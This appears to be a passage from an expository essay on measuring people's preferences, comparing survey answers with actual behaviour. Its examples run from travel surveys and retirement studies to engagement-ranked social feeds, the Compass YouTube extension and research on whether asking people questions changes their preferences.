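The friends' purpose determines which measurement is biased. They want to predict Nadia's evenings, so they count the gap between her words and her acts as an error in her words. If they wanted to know how many evenings she would endorse after unhurried thought, 20 might be right, and last month's 6 would be biased. They can use the same arithmetic for either purpose.

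### One set of tastes, two amounts of noise

Around 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed an influential way to combine the two kinds of data to study how people travel. In a survey, researchers can ask commuters about trains that don't exist yet, at any fare. Records of real journeys show what people do when their own money is at stake, but the fares in those records may hardly vary. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa assumed that people have the same tastes in both settings and that only the amount of noise differs.

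In a simple version, a commuter's value for a journey is V = −(a × minutes + b × dollars), and the probability of choosing the train over the car is

1 / (1 + exp(−μ × (V_train − V_car))).

A higher scale parameter μ means less noisy choices, as a higher α does in the softmax models of Nadia's evenings. We set μ to 1 for real journeys and estimate it for the survey.

Suppose the survey answers give μ × a = 0.10 and μ × b = 0.50, so commuters would pay 20 cents to save a minute. The real journeys give a = 0.05 but can't be used to estimate b, because every fare was the same. Then μ is 2, and b must be 0.25. If commuters like a train exactly as much as driving and its fare then falls by 2 dollars, the survey estimates alone predict that 73 per cent will take it, while the corrected estimates predict 62 per cent. This method takes the relative importance of time and money from the survey and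 uses the real journeys to correct the size of the response. Researchers can also include a separate constant for the survey, in case people overstate their willingness to take the train regardless of the fare.

The method fails if people weigh things differently when it is time to act. If Nadia is present-biased, for example, the ratio between her weights changes from Monday to Tuesday, and no single scale parameter can turn one day's weights into the other's. Researchers can test for this by estimating the two sets of weights separately and checking whether they are proportional.

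### Sorting people by their answers

In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (2025, revised November 2026), Méango, Henry and colleagues do not assume shared tastes. They use people's statements to find out what type of person each one is, even if the statements are inaccurate. In their example, researchers ask two job-seekers how likely they are to accept various jobs. One says 90 per cent for every job, while the other says 90 per cent when the wage is high and 10 per cent otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but they evidently differ in how much they care about the wage.

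This helps with a common problem in studying real choices. Suppose we want to know how much poor health makes older people stop working. We can't simply compare ill people with healthy ones, because people who fall ill may have been less keen on work to begin with. In these invented figures, a survey has sorted 200 people into two types of equal size:

| Type, judged by survey answers | Health | People | Share out of work |
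|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on work | Good | 80 | 10% |
| Keen on work | Poor | 20 | 30% |
| Reluctant | Good | 60 | 40% |
| Reluctant | Poor | 40 | 60% |

Overall, 50 per cent of the ill people are out of work and 23 per cent of the healthy ones, a difference of 27 points. But within each type the difference is only 20 points. The other 7 arise because the reluctant people are ill more often. To remove them, Méango and colleagues calculate the share who would be out of work if everyone had health x:

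sum over types of (share out of work among people of that type with health x) × (that type's share of the population).

That gives 45 per cent for poor health and 25 per cent for good health. The calculation uses people's predictions about themselves only to sort them into groups, so the figures would be the same even if the keen people had said that no illness would ever stop them.

Sorting people by their answers works only if the answers reflect whatever makes some people both more likely to fall ill and more likely to stop work, and if each type includes both ill and healthy people. The method fails if someone with little taste for work gives the same answers as an enthusiast because they sound better. Similarly, if Nadia talks about her novel only to impress people at parties, but talks exactly as a devoted novelist would, we can't tell from her words whether she is devoted to it.

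Answering a survey can also affect what people do later, so researchers often question one group and observe another. They then don't know which answers go with which acts, and can only calculate a range of possible values. In a simulation where the true retirement rate was about 72 per cent, Méango and colleagues could put it between 29 and 79 per cent from actual choices alone. Adding a survey of different people, and comparing men and women separately, narrowed the range to between 41 and 74 per cent, and two further assumptions narrowed it to between 64 and 72 per cent.

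Méango and colleagues applied the method to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey. In 2016, it asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. In 2018, it recorded their actual health and whether they were working. According to the stated probabilities, poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices implied a smaller effect, though it was stronger for people in their fifties than for those approaching retirement age. Combining the two kinds of data gave estimates close to those from actual choices alone. The researchers conclude that, if the sorting worked, people mispredicting their own behaviour was a bigger problem here than hidden differences between ill and healthy people.

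This finding describes what people do when they fall ill, but it doesn't establish what they would endorse. Suppose some of them kept working while ill only because they needed the money, and would have said they ought to stop. Their stated probabilities would then be a poor forecast of their behavior but might be a better guide to what they wanted.

### When people are wrong about themselves

People can also be wrong about why they choose as they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people who regularly deal with email at work descriptions of 16 emails. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the task was routine. Each person saw 15 pairs and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI system help them answer (750 comparisons in all).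 They then ranked the four features by how much each had mattered.

They ranked urgency first, but the correlation between an email's urgency and how strongly they wanted help with it was about zero. For effort the correlation was 0.597, and neither of the other two features had a reliable effect. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with simple rules. A rule that weighted the features by people's own rankings was right 57.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that weighted all four features equally, which was right 58.9 per cent of the time. A rule with weights based on people's choices was right 61.3 per cent of the time.

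Participants gave urgency and effort similar ranks, averaging 2.06 and 2.18, so they did not think effort was unimportant. They also seemed to want help with urgent emails when the reply was routine but not when it was unfamiliar, and these opposite effects of urgency could cancel out. That pattern was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from this study whether this happened.

Participants in the study chose between descriptions and didn't write any emails, so by the usual definition their "behaviour" was stated preference too. The study compares people's answers about particular cases with their general account of those answers. People explained their choices less accurately when they looked back on them later. About 20 per cent of the explanations they gave while choosing mentioned urgency, but 66 per cent of people mentioned it when looking back at the end. Nadia's friends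 would therefore do better to ask what she wants to do this Tuesday than what generally keeps her from writing.

Answers about particular cases can be unstable too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. The results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session.

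When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. This limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If people give an unusual answer 20 per cent of the time, even an observer who knows everyone's usual answer will be wrong in about one case in five.

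Some of this may have been real change. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow changes of mind that come from more thought and ignore changes that come from tiredness or inattention. But a record of choices looks much the same in both cases. A person who stops using six of the eight features may have realised that only two are morally relevant, or may just be bored.

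Unstable answers are also a problem for sorting people into types, because this method assumes that a person's type stays the same between the survey and the decision.

### Feeds that learn from behaviour

The largest practical test of these ideas is the ranking of online feeds. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that over 5 billion people use social media, for more than two hours a day on average. The companies that rank their feeds have enormous records of what users do but very few statements about what they want. A feed ranked by predicted engagement treats engagement as revealed preference. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social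 Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping somebody will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be a safer choice.

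Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a thoughtful part. The user looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability q that the thoughtful part still has something to gain from the next one. There is also a probability p that the item has hooked the impulsive part, which then goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. While the thoughtful part is interested, each item is worth v on average. Every item also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. For a user who visits at all, the averages per visit are:

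benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the ones they went on watching after they had had enough. Suppose Nadia picks up her phone on a Tuesday evening, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| The feed | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
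| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees her visits grow from 5 items to 8 in both the second and third rows, but she gains in one and loses in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit. If the company makes the feed any more moreish, the user suddenly quits. They also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. Longer visits may then go with greater benefit up to a point, but the longest visits still leave the user with no benefit.

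The model makes two assumptions that favor the company. The first is that the company wants to make Nadia happy, and goes wrong only because it takes the length of her visits as a sign of how happy she is. The second is that Nadia can predict how her visits will turn out, so she never keeps using a feed that makes her worse off. If she were naive and thought that p was 0.75 in the last row of the table, she would keep coming back and lose 4 units per visit. The model also assumes that the thoughtful part's view is what Nadia really wants, as economists do when they side with her Sunday plans.

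#### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults to measure how large the gap is for real users. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsing. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be lifted on the spot. People who set a limit are stating how much they want to use their phones, and the limit also restricts how much they do.

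Setting a limit was optional, but 78 per cent of the participants who could set one chose limits that restricted their use, and kept them until the last weeks of the study. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. In a separate random draw, some participants were offered 2.50 dollars for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so using the apps less seems to have weakened the habit.

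Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. In it, people without self-control problems would use the apps less each day, which would reduce their wish to use them on later days. The 22-minute reduction would grow to 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of all use. This estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The participants had also chosen to join the study, in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys had encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal use. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

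Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A company that cut everyone's use by a third would cut too much or too little for most of its users. People can also use an app more than they would like and still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about 20 billion dollars a year in total, while a single platform may be worth 50 billion to over 300 billion dollars a year to them.

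#### Ranking by what users say

A company could ask users which posts they want and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues tested what this might do. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

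Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm had picked tweets that expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so engagement and stated preference conflict here, at least for politics.

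Milli and colleagues then made a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely want to see their opponents insulted, and a feed based on their ratings will then include those insults. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement, so a company with millions of posts might be able to find civil posts from the other side that users would like to read.

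A quick yes or no to each of twenty tweets is also a long way from a reflective preference. Some users might have answered differently if they had first thought about what they wanted from Twitter, or whether they wanted to use it at all.

#### Reflection inside the feed

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built *Compass* to get people to do some of this thinking while they scroll. It is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and Compass asks them about videos that may or may not fit. It also suggests new preferences. For instance, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may ask whether they want to avoid video games. From time to time, it summarises what they have been watching.

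Compass also acts on the answers. If fewer than 6 per cent of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos in a background tab, plays them and likes them, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more of them. The algorithm learns from behaviour, so Compass in effect translates the user's statements into fake behaviour. If that doesn't work, it inserts videos directly into the feed.

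In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version with the same settings page but no prompts or continuous adjustment. Each was asked to complete up to five half-hour sessions. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while only one person in the other group did so, once. Another member of that group forgot that the system existed. Videos that users had said they wanted made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 per cent without it.

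It isn't clear how much of this difference came from reflection. Compass ran its background searches an average of 21.5 times per person, compared with 5.9 in the other group, and Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to that. Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with only 15 people, these two differences could easily be due to chance.

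The participants mostly wrote preferences about topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and seldom about how much or how compulsively they watched. If Nadia used Compass, she might ask for more videos about Victorian shipping and get them. Her feed would then match her stated preferences much better, but she might still spend Tuesday evening watching it instead of writing chapter nine.

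### Whether asking changes the answer

Compass is based on the assumption that its prompts help people notice what they want, but the prompts might instead give people new wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people often form their preferences on the spot, and that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". They cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Choosing something can also make people like it more, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain. If Nadia had no settled view about the novel before her weekend of thinking, the weekend may have created the view that her friends think it revealed.

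One reply is that people facing an unfamiliar question have to form a preference, and do it better with help. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system in which a language model talks to people about what they value. In one study, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples among other agents' orchards and said whether it was behaving respectfully. The system guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others they might consider, and the participants explained why these did or didn't matter. In a second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each person then judged 50 new cases. A model given the whole conversation predicted these judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than one given only examples and explanations.

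This shows that the conversations contained information that carried over to new cases. It doesn't answer Kanwal and Tran's objection, because people judged the 50 cases after the conversation. If the conversation had changed their views, a model given the conversation would also have had an advantage in predicting their judgements. To tell whether the conversation revealed people's views or changed them, Blair and colleagues would need judgements from people who hadn't had the conversation, or from the same people some weeks later.

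A stronger reply is that leaving people alone with a feed changes their preferences too. The experiment with phone limits suggests that using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. Kanwal and Tran accept this and conclude that designers should take responsibility for how their systems influence people. They want preferences to change only in ways that people would endorse on reflection and that don't involve manipulation. That standard is partly circular, since the same system may have shaped the reflection, but it rules out some influences, such as a prompt that works only if the user doesn't know its purpose.

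Researchers can also measure how asking people about their goals affects what they later say and do. They could question a random half of a group and compare both halves months later. Nadia's friends have no comparison group, but they could stop mentioning the novel for a while. If she still wants to write it after a winter in which nobody has asked about it, their questions are less likely to be what sustains the wish.
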